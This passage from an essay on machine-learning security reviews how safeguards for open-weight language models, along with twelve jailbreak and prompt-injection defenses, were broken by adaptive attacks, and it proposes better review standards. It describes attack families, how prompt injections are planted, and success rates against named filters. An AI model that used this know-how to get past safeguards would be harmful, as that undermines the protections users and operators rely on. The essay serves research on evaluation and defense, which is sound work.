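By then, TAR's designers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had found a separate problem themselves. In October 2024, they announced on their code page that some of their training data was contaminated, and released a second version of the model. Qi and colleagues used the new version for most of their tests, at the designers' request. It no longer produced dangerous information in the chat format, but it also declined to answer too many harmless biology questions, a drawback that a test of dangerous knowledge alone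 would have missed.

The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that the defenses hid much of the knowledge rather than removing it. The knowledge came back after training on material that does not contain it, which could not have happened if the model had really lost it.

Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients became extremely large in the first few steps of fine-tuning, which probably damaged the model before it could relearn anything. When they kept the early steps stable, the attack reliably recovered most of the model's accuracy. This resembles the gradient masking that made image defenses look robust in 2018, because TAR interfered with one way of searching for harmful weights but left them reachable by other means.

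### Narrower claims

Qi and colleagues leave open whether durable safeguards are possible. They argue that designers should say exactly which attacks a safeguard is supposed to withstand, and compare this with the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to a buyer even if the safe isn't unbreakable. A safeguard that only prevents well-meaning users from accidentally removing a model's refusals may also be worth having, provided that nobody advertises it as a defense against determined attackers.

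They also object to averaging results over many attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues had tested TAR against 28 "adversaries", but for biology, 20 of these were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. Two of the 28 used a method that updates only a small part of the model and takes less computing power, and the designers' own results showed that it largely defeated TAR. If 26 attacks left a model's score at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be about 28%. That would look like a success, but an attacker would choose one of the two that work.

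Tamirisa and colleagues narrowed their main claim about TAR between the August 2024 preprint and the version published at ICLR 2025. They wrote in the preprint's abstract that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, then changed "thousands" to "hundreds" in the published version. The attacks in the critique ran for 1,000 steps, so they count more clearly against the original claim than against the revised one.

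Qi and colleagues' critique became milder too. In one abstract of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, on ICLR's website, they warn against "over-reliance on such methods in their current state". In the final paper's abstract, they ask for "more careful characterization" of the methods' limits. Either change could have come from reviewers, the authors' own second thoughts, or contact between the two teams. Qi and colleagues had checked their copies of both defenses with the designers, and thanked several of them in the paper.

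ICLR had good reason to accept both TAR and a paper that broke it. TAR was an early attempt at a hard problem and made some attacks less reliable, while the critique corrected readers' expectations of it. Both papers also appeared in the same proceedings, so a reader who finds the defense there is more likely to find the critique than readers of the Sabre paper were to find the critique of Sabre.

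### Whether later work supports the second critique

Later assessments agree that current safeguards do not withstand much fine-tuning. In a November 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) estimated that current techniques could withstand "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best" steps of adversarial fine-tuning. That is far below TAR's original claim and at the low end of its revised one. Casper's research had also found about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

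Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI were able to tamper with all 21 leading open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. This confirms that the problem is still unsolved in the models people use. It is weaker evidence about RepNoise and TAR, research methods that go beyond the usual refusal training.

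*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a preprint from May 2026, is the most direct follow-up. It tested TAR and SEAM, a newer defense designed to make a model's general abilities deteriorate if someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. It used two known attacks that require no fine-tuning. One edits the model to weaken its refusals, and the other works through the model's input. The editing attack was much more effective than the input attack on the larger models, and it usually made both defenses fail far more often than without an attack. TAR held up considerably better than SEAM.

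These results support the critique's broader point that a safeguard tested against one kind of attack may fail against another. They also fit the critique's finding that harmful knowledge remains in a defended model, since an attack that adds no knowledge to the model can bring it out. But they do not show that TAR fails where its designers claimed it would work, because those claims covered only fine-tuning.

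The preprint also tests a different form of TAR. Qi and colleagues studied the version that suppresses dangerous biological knowledge, which was the main subject of the TAR paper. Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies of a version that refuses harmful requests, for which TAR's designers had reported only a marginal benefit. Their main results count a request as successful if any of up to 96 variants of the editing attack worked, so they don't show the success rate of a single attempt. However, a determined attacker could try that many variants, and far fewer were often enough.

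### What took the place of a new attack

The reasons suggested here for the two acceptances are inferred from the papers, not from the reviews that ICLR posts on OpenReview. A reviewer looking for technical novelty could have objected to either paper. Hönig and colleagues stressed how little effort their methods took, and Qi and colleagues got some of their most striking results by rerunning someone else's code.

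An unusually large number of people needed to know the art paper's result. Artists had downloaded these tools millions of times and were making decisions based on them, whereas most image defenses in the earlier attack papers had few users outside research. The user study was also a contribution in its own right. It required new data, it answered an objection that the Glaze team had raised against an earlier attack, and nobody could have predicted its numbers just from knowing that the cleaning methods existed.

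RepNoise and TAR had no comparable group of users, and Qi and colleagues did not run a large human study. They instead used the two defenses as case studies in how an evaluation goes wrong. From each failure they drew advice that applies to other safeguards, such as repeating an attack with different random seeds and reporting the worst result. Governments were considering whether developers should be responsible for what others do with their open-weight models, and official guidance had begun to mention durable safeguards as one way to manage the risk. An overstated result could therefore affect a law or a release decision as well as later research.

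Both acceptances are evidence that an attack paper doesn't have to break many defenses. Carlini and colleagues had the impression that published attack papers tend to cover eight or more, but the paper on art protection tools covered three and the one on open-weight safeguards covered two. Breadth may matter less when a paper also interests people who will never use the defense, or when the defense already has many users.

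Some of these reasons are easier to reuse than others. Another popular protection tool would justify another user study, because its users would need the results. The advice about repeating attacks, however, was most valuable the first time it was given. Besides breaking published defenses, Kuo and colleagues proposed one of their own, a training method that made the attacks they had tested less successful.

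## Twelve language-model defenses broken, and what reviewers can check in jailbreak research

Most people who attack a language model do it by writing text for the model to read, without touching its weights. Many published defenses are meant to stop that text from doing harm. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) broke twelve of these defenses. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The 14 researchers, including Tramèr, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations.

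They concluded, as in 2018 and 2020, that designers had not tested their defenses against attacks adapted to them. But defenses for language models are harder to review than defenses for image classifiers, and some checks that would have caught Sabre's errors have no equivalent for text.

### The twelve defenses

The defenses address two different problems, jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. In a prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by planting instructions in a web page, email or file, and the model follows them while working for the user, perhaps by sending out private data. Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the twelve defenses against prompt injection and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. Their paper is therefore much stronger evidence about prompt injection than about jailbreaks.

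Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that an algorithm tuned against known attacks. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four are filters, which are separate classifiers that check for malicious text.

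The last two defenses rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model a hidden test task along with the outside text and raises an alarm if the model fails that task. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same actions again, the outside text is probably causing them.

The table gives the success rates of the team's automated attacks. "Fixed attacks" are prompts collected in advance. The rows are not comparable with each other because the team mostly followed each defense designer's own test.

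| Type | Defense | Result with fixed attacks, where given | Result with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | As low as 1% | Over 95% for each |
| Prompting | RPO | | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Training | MetaSecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | | Over 90% for each |
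| Filter | PIGuard | | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defense |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the defense |

PIGuard held up best, but a filter that misses 71% of attacks is not much protection against someone who is trying.

At least four of the twelve had passed review at leading conferences: Circuit Breakers at NeurIPS 2024, MELON at ICML 2025, Data Sentinel at IEEE S&P 2025, and PIGuard at ACL 2025. MELON's title calls it a "provable defense". Others were products, such as Google's Model Armor, or common practices, such as Prompt Sandwiching. The team's source for Prompt Sandwiching was an online guide by Sander Schulhoff, who was also on the team.

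Some of the designers had a lot of experience with attacks, so their teams very likely knew about adaptive attacks. David Wagner, who broke defensive distillation with Carlini in 2016, helped design both StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attacks for *The Attacker Moves Second*, also helped design StruQ.

### Four ways of searching for an attack

All the attacks repeat the same loop: propose some text, score how well it worked, keep the best candidates, and revise them. Nasr and colleagues used four families of search, which differ mainly in who or what proposes the text.

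Gradient methods are the closest to PGD, but they work less well on text because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount the way they can a pixel's brightness. The team used a gradient method only on RPO and generally recommends the other families. In reinforcement learning, a second language model proposes the attacks, and the attackers train it on the scores. Each test case got 160 attempts, in 32 sessions of five. The search method also uses a language model to propose attacks, but instead of training it, the attackers show it earlier attempts with feedback and ask for new variants.

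People carried out the fourth family of attacks. More than 500 took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat all 40 challenges. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

On a selected subset of the challenges, the search method succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, counted together, succeeded 100% of the time. The search method therefore missed attacks that somebody in a large crowd could find, but the result does not show that a typical person does better than the search method. The comparison dates from 2025, and the gap may be smaller now because the models that propose the attacks have improved a great deal.

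### Old ideas and newer tools

Like the team that broke thirteen image defenses in 2020, Nasr and colleagues did not claim a fundamentally new attack. They wrote that existing ideas are enough "when applied adaptively and carefully". In 2020, the same point was a strong reply to the objection that the attacks weren't novel, because the defenses' designers already had the same tools.

The reply is weaker in this case. The search method builds on software released in 2025, after several of the defenses had come out, and the reinforcement learning attack starts from a closed model that most researchers cannot get and that has had no safety training. A designer in 2024 could not have run either attack in that form. But designers could always have tried to break their own defenses by hand, and the competition suggests this would often have worked.

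Nasr and colleagues also slightly overstated the problem when they called the evaluation of language-model defenses "strictly *worse*" than the field's practice a decade earlier. Tramèr and colleagues had estimated that almost no image defense in 2017 came with an adaptive attack, so there was little room for evaluation to get worse. Nasr and colleagues themselves mention language-model defenses whose designers had run automated attacks, although generic ones.

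A reviewer could reasonably have asked for clearer threat models, as Reviewer 2 did in 2020. The paper defines three levels of access: to the full model, to its scores, and only to the text it produces. Its summary of the twelve experiments lists the test and attack used on each defense but omits the level of access. This matters for the filters because the search attack received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, while a real attacker might see only that a message had failed.

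MELON's designers implicitly assumed that an attacker would not know the harmless request used in the second run. They could object that the 95% result falls outside their threat model, because that attacker knew everything about the defense. The same objection would not apply to the 76% result, because that attacker knew nothing about MELON.

USENIX Security published the paper in 2026. The October 2025 preprint was already marked as under review. No public reviews have turned up from USENIX or any earlier venue, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer complained about novelty or whether another conference had rejected the paper first.

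### An earlier attack paper at ICLR 2025

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) had made a similar point 18 months earlier in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They combined hand-written text, sometimes adapted to the model, with an automatic random search. They reported a 100% attack success rate, as judged by GPT-4, on twelve models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. Croce and Andriushchenko had also worked on RobustBench, and Andriushchenko helped design Circuit Breakers, which Nasr and colleagues later broke.

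The targets were mostly general-purpose models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. R2D2, which its designers had trained to resist one automated attack, is most similar to the published defenses in earlier sections. The paper therefore mostly showed that ordinary safety training does not stop a determined attacker, and it refuted few specific claims.

Andriushchenko and colleagues first presented the work at an ICML 2024 workshop on AI safety, where they reported a success rate of "nearly 100%". EPFL, their university, publicized it in a news article, *Can we convince AI to answer harmful requests?*, and ICLR accepted it as a poster for 2025. This account relies on the decision and later events, not on the reviews. In March 2026, Paper Digest, a website that ranks papers by influence, placed it tenth among all ICLR 2025 papers. The ranking measures attention more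 than quality, but it shows that the word "simple" in the title did not put readers off.

The same conference gave one of its top awards to a related paper by Xiangyu Qi and seven colleagues. Qi also led the critique of fine-tuning safeguards. According to ICLR (2025), *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* traces many simple jailbreaks to a shared weakness in how developers train models to refuse. The ICLR awards committee started with 36 candidates and ranked the finalists partly on theoretical insight. One award is weak evidence, but ICML also gave a best paper award in 2018 to a paper that offered one explanation for most of its breaks.

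### Why a jailbreak defense is harder to review

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argued in a 2025 position paper that adversarial machine-learning problems involving language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than older ones. ICML published the paper in 2026 as *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Image attacks are limited in how much they may change the image because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A language model should not give instructions for a weapon whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Two research teams can therefore test the same defense against very different attackers and report attack success rates that may not be comparable.

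Reviewers of jailbreak research also cannot use some easy checks, such as the gray-image argument against Sabre. No prompt is guaranteed to defeat every jailbreak defense, so a reported attack success rate of 0% may be suspicious but is never impossible. Reviewers can still compare attacks, since an attacker who knows the defense should not do worse than one who does not.

Judging whether an attack worked is harder for jailbreaks than for image classifiers, whose labels are either right or wrong. Researchers at first searched the model's replies for certain phrases, and now they usually have another language model judge them. Rando and colleagues list several problems with these judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even when it contains nothing harmful. Attackers can fool the judge as well as the model. If a defense includes a filter that resembles the judge, the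 defense may get a nearly perfect score because the two make the same mistakes. People aren't fully reliable judges either, since a non-expert may be unable to tell whether dangerous instructions would work.

A judge's errors also add up when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as harmful, its errors add about one percentage point to the attack success rate with one attempt per request. With 160 attempts per request, as in the reinforcement learning attacks, the judge would record at least one false success for about 80% of requests if its errors were independent, even if the model never produced anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

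Prompt injection is easier to score. In AgentDojo, the simulated environment the team used for eight of the twelve defenses, a program can check whether the model took the action the attacker wanted.

Experiments on closed models can be hard to reproduce. A company may update its model without telling anyone, so a reviewer who repeats an experiment a month later may be testing a different system. The company may also have added a filter, and then outsiders can't tell whether the model or the filter stopped an attack. But in the image research, critics could usually work from released code or rebuild the defense themselves.

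For image classifiers, an algorithm such as PGD finds far better attacks than a person could, which is why AutoAttack could become a standard test. For language models, however, Rando and colleagues found that people still did better than automated methods. It is much harder for a reviewer to ask a designer to recruit 500 motivated strangers than to run a program.

Finally, researchers have not agreed on how much effort to allow an attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume a large amount of computing power, as cryptographers do. They argue that a defense is not secure if a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break it in 24 hours. That rule is sensible for a model whose weights are public, but a company that runs its own model can limit attempts or close accounts, so the number of attempts allowed may be the most important part of the threat model.

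Rando and colleagues also consider counterarguments. Researchers may be struggling because they have moved from a toy problem to a real one, which would be an improvement. Preventing jailbreaks could also be easier than classifying every image correctly, since the model only has to avoid certain outputs. They reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many ways, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but see little progress in stopping the worst attack, as opposed to the average one.

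### What stopping 98 of 100 prompts means

Suppose a designer tests a defense on 100 known jailbreak prompts, each asking for something different, and the defense stops 98 of them. The designer reports an attack success rate of 2%.

Even as an estimate of how the defense handles similar prompts, this is rough. With only 100 prompts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Suppose, though, that it really is 2%, and that the attacker may now try again. If a single attempt at request *j* succeeds with probability *q<sub>j</sub>*, and attempts are independent, the share of requests that succeed within *k* attempts is

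$$S(k)=\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\big[1-(1-q_j)^k\big]$$

The designer's test shows only that the average of the *q<sub>j</sub>* is about 2%. If every request has the same 2% chance, an attacker who makes 50 attempts at each will succeed on 64% of them. If two requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, 50 attempts at each will still succeed on 2%. These are the two extremes, and a test with one attempt per request gives the same result for both.

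An attacker who adapts is a bigger problem. The formula applies only if every attempt is like the last, but a real attacker learns from failures and changes the prompt. The designer measured an average over a list of old prompts, while the attacker needs only one prompt that works, and it does not have to be on the list. In the extreme case, a defense could store the 98 prompts and block exact copies. It would still score 98%, but anyone could get past it by changing a word. Real defenses are less crude, but several of the twelve used known attacks in their design, so doing well on similar attacks proved little.

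In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack leading models from early 2026 in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time when only the first attempt counted, and 8.3–19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds and could change its approach after seeing earlier replies.

Some of this increase may come from repeated attempts rather than adaptation. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 15 independent attempts about 14% of the time, without learning anything. The results clearly show that one attempt is too few, but a fair test of adaptation would also need an attacker that gets 15 attempts without feedback. The two results for MELON are better evidence that adaptation helps, since knowledge of the defense raised the search attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

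An average over scenarios can also hide a weakness. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. Both scenario figures are imprecise, because the 945 transcripts Jain and colleagues released work out to only 15 runs per model in each scenario. The gap is still large enough to matter to someone choosing a model for that task.

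### What reviewers could ask for

A reviewer can judge a defense without breaking it. The reviewer should first ask for a plainly worded threat model that states who the attacker is, whether they can see the model's scores or only its replies, whether they know how the defense works, and how many attempts they get. For jailbreaks, it should also explain what counts as a harmful reply and who decides. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues already asked image researchers for a threat model, but in that field a limit on pixel changes defined much of it.

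Reviewers can next ask for an adaptive attack and its budget. The designer in the example could report the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and the result for the worst category of request. If the rate is still rising at the end, the test stopped too early. The designer should also run the same attack on the model without the defense, because an attack that fails there too can't show whether the defense works. Nasr and colleagues suggest that designers also spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, since they know best where it might be weak.

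A reviewer can also ask for code, and for a version of the defense that people can easily type prompts into. Most errors in the image defenses, including the faulty attack on stochastic activation pruning, became known only after someone had the code. A paper about a closed model should at least give the version and the date, and ideally repeat the main result on an open model.

Reviewers need a different test for attack papers. Rando and colleagues name two good reasons to write one: to show a real security problem, or to advance scientific understanding. They want researchers to state which reason applies and reviewers to judge the paper accordingly. Under this rule, a paper that breaks a widely used filter would not need a new method, because showing the danger to users is the contribution. A paper that claims scientific value would have to study a problem defined well enough to measure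 progress. The rule would prevent many arguments about novelty, although researchers could still disagree about how many users make a defense important.

### Cost, misuse and partial protection

Strong attacks take a lot of computation. One common gradient-based attack takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a single short piece of text. Few university groups could also pay for a competition like the one Nasr and colleagues ran. If reviewers demanded both, only large companies could publish defenses.

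But reviewers can keep the demand proportionate to the claim. A small group can attack its own defense for an afternoon, report that it did so, and claim only that the defense survived that attack. Designers have little incentive to try very hard to break their own defenses, as Carlini complained in 2020, so a reviewer who asks for a stated attack budget at least makes any lack of effort visible.

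The misuse objection is more serious for language models than it was for images, because a working jailbreak can help someone do harm on the day it appears, while an attack on an image network mostly made it mislabel a photograph. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that others could misuse their automated attack, but argue that keeping the results private would be more dangerous, because companies would keep deploying defenses that only appear to work. They told the companies whose models they used in the competition about the event.

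This objection applies much more to attack code than to defense code. A reviewer who wants to check a defense mainly needs the defense itself, and releasing it reveals no working jailbreak. Researchers can share the most dangerous prompts privately with the defense's designers and the reviewers, but then others cannot fully check the attack.

Some designers may answer that secrecy is part of their protection. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses game theory to examine a version of this claim for image classifiers. A defender chooses whether to use a defended network, and an attacker chooses whether to prepare attacks on a defended or an undefended one. In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, both sides did best by always choosing the defended network, so the defender would gain nothing by hiding the choice. On ImageNet, the defender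 did best by choosing at random, which works only if the attacker does not know which network was chosen.

Secrecy can therefore have some value, but the defender in this game hides a choice that is easy to change, whereas anyone can read the design of a published defense in the paper. The experiments also do not cover language models.

The best objection is that an imperfect defense may still be useful. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attackers. A company can combine a filter with monitoring and account bans, and if a jailbreak that used to take five minutes now takes two days, most people will give up. Rando and colleagues accept that layered systems have protected users, but worry that the added complexity and secrecy make careful testing impossible.

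Reviewers have no reason to reject a defense because it only makes attacks harder, provided that the designers claim this and measure it. They can measure it by counting the attempts, hours or dollars that a capable attacker needs with and without the defense. Qi and colleagues recommended the same idea for fine-tuning safeguards, with ratings like those given to safes. Blocking 98 of 100 old prompts doesn't show how much harder attacks have become. A measurement of the attacker's effort would also be easier to check, because a critic could refute it by showing an attack that takes less. The designers could then publish a lower figure without giving up the whole defense.

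### Signs of change in 2026

There is little evidence yet that new defense papers meet these demands. There appears to be no count of how many 2026 papers include an adaptive attack with a stated budget, so there is no figure to compare with the estimates Tramèr's team made for image defenses. Jain and colleagues report that most safety benchmarks still use attacks collected in advance. Their own attackers' prompts had little in common with those in existing benchmarks, so a defense could do well on those benchmarks without being tested against prompts like theirs.

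Better tools are appearing, however. Jain and colleagues released their scenarios and the program that runs the attacks. They also found that three attacking models together uncovered up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, so using several models is a fairly easy way to strengthen a test.

A June 2026 preprint by Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, listed by the Munich machine-learning research center MCML, goes further toward a standard test. It presents IHO, an automated attack that needs only the model's replies and a judge. Against a model that combined Circuit Breakers with a separate detector, IHO did considerably better than earlier attacks without being adapted to that defense. The researchers hope it will help standardize the testing of jailbreak defenses.

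If IHO works as well as reported, a reviewer could ask for an IHO result, just as reviewers of image defenses can ask for AutoAttack. It would share AutoAttack's weakness of being a fixed test, and its dependence on the judge would be another weakness. But running it would cost a defense's designer far less than holding a competition, and if the defense failed, no human attacker would be needed to refute it.

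## Conference rules and proposals for refutations and negative results

Even careful reviewers will accept some defenses that do not work, and machine-learning conferences have few ways to correct the record when someone later finds the flaw. In 2025, a group of researchers proposed that conferences create a separate track for refutations. NeurIPS has not created one, but in 2026 it added a category for negative results, widened its datasets track to cover critiques of evaluations, and adopted a long-running reproducibility program.

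### The proposed "Refutations and Critiques" track

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, a NeurIPS 2025 position paper, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note that a journal can retract a paper or attach a correction to it. The largest machine-learning conferences, however, have no editors who can remove a paper after accepting it, and nobody can make its authors withdraw it.

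Researchers who find flaws in a published paper have poor options for reporting them. One found that a new training algorithm had been compared with a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Others comment on OpenReview, where few people look later, or write a blog post, as Carlini did about Sabre. Schaeffer and colleagues call the use of blog posts "digital frontier justice". Blog posts favor the criticized authors, who can deny the problem until people lose interest because their paper has passed peer review and the critique has not.

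One of their examples is a privacy paper that won an award at ICML in 2022. The paper claimed that dataset condensation, which replaces a training set with a much smaller artificial one, could produce models that were both accurate and private. Carlini, Vitaly Feldman and Milad Nasr replied in a preprint that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative and did worse than a standard one. They also objected that one assumption in the paper's proof was stronger than its conclusion, which can make even a valid proof useless.

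Schaeffer and colleagues chose the name "Refutations and Critiques" over "Reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. They cite several security breaks to support this point, including the 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients. Rerunning the designers' own attack on the k-winners-take-all defense, for example, would have confirmed the reported accuracy, even though a better attack reduced that accuracy to almost zero.

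They also want conferences to allow critiques of papers that make no testable claim. Carlini complained in 2020 that the designers of InstaHide, a method for protecting training data, called it private without defining the word, so there was no specific claim to disprove.

### How the track would judge a critique

Reviewers would apply four criteria:

- **Rigor.** The evidence must be strong enough for reviewers to check it independently.
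- **Substance.** The critique must concern a central claim, method or assumption. Reviewers should reject papers that only dispute credit or pick at details.
- **Constructiveness.** The critique must help future research and address the work rather than the people who did it.
- **Significance.** Reviewers should consider how influential the criticized work is and how much the critique changes what the field believes.

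The proposal's list of criteria does not include a new method, so an attack that uses old tools would not be marked down for that. The significance criterion is less helpful to someone who has broken one little-known defense. The proposal is also mainly about papers from machine-learning conferences, so it might not cover Sabre or AI-Guardian, both published at IEEE S&P.

Reviewers would check that the criticized authors knew about the objections and had a chance to respond, and the conference might publish their reply, as journals do. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest inviting these authors to take part in the review "in a unique capacity", but do not settle whether they could vote.

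Past defense breaks support letting designers respond to a critique but not block it. Designers have confirmed many attacks and found a bug in at least one, but Sabre's designers kept Carlini waiting for weeks. If a critique had to wait for a reply from the designers, they could block it by staying silent, so the track for critiques would need a deadline for replies.

Contacting a defense's designers also makes anonymous review harder. Tramèr's team wrote to all thirteen design teams before submitting its 2020 paper, so any designer assigned to review it could have guessed who wrote it. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that hiding authors' names may be unrealistic for some critiques, for example when the evidence includes public exchanges about code.

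### Whether main tracks reject refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that critical papers are often harder to publish than others, because reviewers may not care about the criticized work or may have helped write it. They admit that they rely on anecdotes and personal experience, and that conferences have accepted some critical papers and given awards to a few, such as a 2021 study that questioned years of reported progress in reinforcement learning.

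Papers that break defenses are a fairly good test of this argument, and they show that main tracks accept at least some refutations. ICML gave one a best paper award in 2018, NeurIPS accepted one in 2020, and ICLR accepted two in 2025. Readers don't always ignore refutations either. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a critique with only 2% as many citations as the well-known paper on adversarial examples it criticizes, but the attack on defensive distillation was cited very often, probably because it gave other researchers a tool as well as a refutation.

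The argument for a separate track is stronger when limited to breaks of a single defense, such as Sabre. These have mostly appeared outside the main conferences, perhaps because the critics never submitted them. Such a track could help by giving people who expect rejection somewhere to send their work.

### Objections to a separate track

The proposal answers three objections, including that important refutations already get published, which is partly true, and that the track would attract trivial or hostile papers. Schaeffer and colleagues rely on their criteria and on published replies to prevent this, but rewarding critiques of influential work gives people a reason to target famous papers. In research on defenses, a shortage of critics has been a bigger problem than trivial or hostile critiques.

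The third objection is that a refutation may itself be wrong, as with the faulty 2018 attack on stochastic activation pruning. Schaeffer and colleagues propose strict review and several rounds of discussion with the criticized authors. This process might have caught the error, because the defense's designers knew how their method was supposed to work.

The proposers of a refutations track say less about its status. Their model is the datasets and benchmarks track that NeurIPS created in 2021 because too few people were doing such work. Its papers appear in the same proceedings as main-track papers, so a separate track need not have lower status. But refutations may have a narrower audience than datasets, because they mostly interest people who know the original paper, while a dataset is useful even to people who have never heard of its rivals.

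A separate track could also make it easier for reviewers to reject a break from the main track. In 2016, a Euro S&P reviewer wrote that the attack on defensive distillation belonged at a machine-learning venue. A reviewer who found a break unoriginal could say that it belonged in the refutations track. The 2018 paper might then have ended up there, with no chance of a main-track award. To prevent this, a conference would have to tell main-track reviewers not to reject a paper just because another track exists.

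The added work for reviewers depends on how many refutations are submitted. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid main-track submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If one in a hundred accepted papers drew a refutation the next year, reviewers would have about 53 more papers to read, an increase of roughly a quarter of one percent. Finding qualified reviewers would be harder than handling the extra volume, since the people best qualified to review a break are often the few who write such papers.

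Coding agents could greatly increase the number of refutations. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 participants used agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. Automated judges found a false or contested claim in 23% of them, or about 510 papers. If even half of those findings became submissions, a refutations track would need hundreds of expert reviewers. Many of the findings might also be wrong, since independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

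The NeurIPS 2025 panel *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem* included the proposal and a paper about a related problem, the mass production of survey articles by AI.

### Contribution types at NeurIPS 2026

NeurIPS (2026) asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. Reviewers use the same form for all five types but interpret the criteria differently for each. Neither authors nor reviewers can change the type after submission, so choosing the wrong one can hurt a good paper.

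A paper that breaks a defense could plausibly go under General or Negative Results, or to the Evaluations & Datasets Track (formerly the datasets and benchmarks track). That track has its own contribution types, including one for "stress-testing" earlier evaluations. The table paraphrases the guidelines for the three choices.

| Choice | What counts as original | What counts as significant |
|---|---|---|
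| Main track, General | New insight from evaluating existing methods counts as much as a new method | Others are likely to use or build on the work, or it reaches unique conclusions about existing data |
| Main track, Negative Results | The result must be surprising and contradict a popular belief | The result should change how the field approaches an important question |
| Evaluations & Datasets, stress-testing | Exposing how evaluations fail, or showing the limits of established practice | Meaningful insight into how reliable existing evaluations are |

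Negative Results is the most demanding of the three. The NeurIPS guidelines set a high bar for both its significance and its originality. Authors must explain why an experiment failed, using careful experiments, proofs or both, rather than just report the failure. They do not have to offer a remedy.

The guidelines give the example of a paper proving that a linear classifier cannot separate classes divided by a curved boundary. The result is very important and the proof could be rigorous, but the paper would not meet the originality rule because the result would surprise nobody.

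The two papers that NeurIPS gives as examples of Negative Results are broader than most refutations. One proves that certain definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once. The other uses experiments to show that the usual explanations of why machine-learning models perform well on new data do not work for deep networks. Neither is aimed at a particular method or group of methods, so they offer little help in judging whether a break of a defense belongs in this category.

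### How the 2020 study would fare

Under its 2020 rules, NeurIPS accepted the paper that broke thirteen defenses, although Reviewer 3 objected that neither the problem nor the attacks were new. In 2026, it would probably have had its worst chance of acceptance under Negative Results. It would still meet the standard for analysis, since the team explained why each defense failed, and it could be considered significant, because Reviewer 3 had called the evaluation of defenses a burning issue.

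The paper would have difficulty showing originality. The team could argue that many researchers believed adaptive attacks had fixed the evaluation of defenses, and that thirteen failures contradicted this belief. The result had surprised even Carlini. But under the 2026 guidelines, Reviewer 3's objection that the problem was not new would be a direct reason to reject the paper, and Carlini's admission that the breaks offered no new deep lesson would make that objection harder to answer.

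The General category, which is meant for most submissions, would be a safer choice for this paper than the one named after negative results. Reviewer 3's complaint about old techniques would matter little there, because new insight from evaluating existing methods is enough. The team would still have to show that it had learned something new, but not that the result contradicted a popular belief.

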